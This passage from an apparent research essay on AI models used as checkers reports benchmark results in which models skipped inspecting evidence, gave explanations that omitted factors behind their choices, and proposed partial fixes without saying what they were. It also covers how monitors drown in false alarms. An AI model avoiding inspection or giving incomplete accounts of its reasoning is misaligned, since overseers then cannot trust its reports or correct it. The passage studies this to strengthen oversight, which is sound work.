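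Almost all the reasons the models gave for skipping were comparisons of costs and benefits, and none were classified as willful ignorance. This is weak evidence about their motives, because the sorting rules put any explanation that compared costs and benefits in the cost-benefit category, and every scenario supplied numbers to compare. The models' explanations also omitted factors that had affected their decisions.

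Changing the scenarios gives better evidence. The experiment used selected cases in which a model had skipped the evidence. With the duty to fix any problem it found removed, o3 inspected the evidence in 64% of its cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 8%, and GPT-5.5 in none of its 23. Something like willful ignorance may therefore have affected o3, but because the cases were selected, 64% is not its usual rate.

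Three of the models, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, behaved differently when requesting the report would trigger a mandatory review that might cancel the project. They inspected almost every time, which a wish to avoid bad news would not explain. The benchmark's author suggests that such wording may make inspection look like a required procedure.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so these rates don't describe the best checkers now available. The scenarios were also single written exercises with points at stake. They stated that evidence existed, whereas a checker at work might first have to notice that something was missing.

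If the checker is software, an employer can take away its choice of whether to look at the evidence, which isn't possible with a person. A program can fetch the test results and show them to the checker every time. Some evidence, such as a week of new tests, is too expensive to gather every time, so the employer has to decide when the checker should ask for it.

The inspection game applies to AI auditors too, so training can also discourage them from looking. Agarwal and colleagues trained one small model to write programs and another to write tests meant to break them, and tried to prevent this problem by adjusting both models' rewards during training. The share of tasks with a wrong program fell from 62% to 29%, while with fixed rewards it stayed near 60%. However, they trained each version only once. On a separate set of problems, the adjusted version also declined more tasks and solved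 fewer than one trained with fixed rewards.

### Findings that nobody acts on

Even a checker that always looks may have little effect if nobody uses its findings. Pande and Datla (2016), in *Fighting Pollution with Data*, describe how factory owners in Gujarat sued in 2005 to end the original audits, complaining that the pollution board had never done anything with them. The court kept the audits, but in 2010 it ordered the board to ensure that their data "does not collect dust in the archives of the office". The board had neglected the reports because it believed they were too inaccurate to support enforcement.

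A monitor who receives mostly false alarms from an automated checker may reach the same conclusion. Suppose a checker examines 10,000 harmless actions and 10 harmful ones each day, and flags 0.5% of the harmless actions and nine of the harmful ones. The monitor gets 59 alerts, of which 50 are false. If she has time for only half of them and can't tell which are false, she will find four or five of the ten harmful actions, although the checker flagged nine.

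A checker can block a single command without waiting for a human overseer. But someone still has to find out why an agent keeps trying to delete backups and decide whether to withdraw the agent. In SAFE, finding a problem didn't always lead to a clear response. Opus 4.8 inspected most often but halted least often afterwards, in 53% of the cases it inspected. When GPT-5.5 and o3 chose to launch with a partial fix, over 90% of their explanations didn't specify what the fix would be. Many of these problems were minor, but a monitor who received such a plan couldn't check whether anyone had carried it out.

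The person who receives the findings may also have a reason not to read them. If the bank manager chooses the checker and its alerts go only to her, she can pick one that rarely checks, or leave its alerts unopened as she did with the test report. The bank could also send serious findings to someone with no stake in the launch, and give that person the power to stop the launch. It could occasionally plant a serious alert too, and record how long people take to open it and what they do next.
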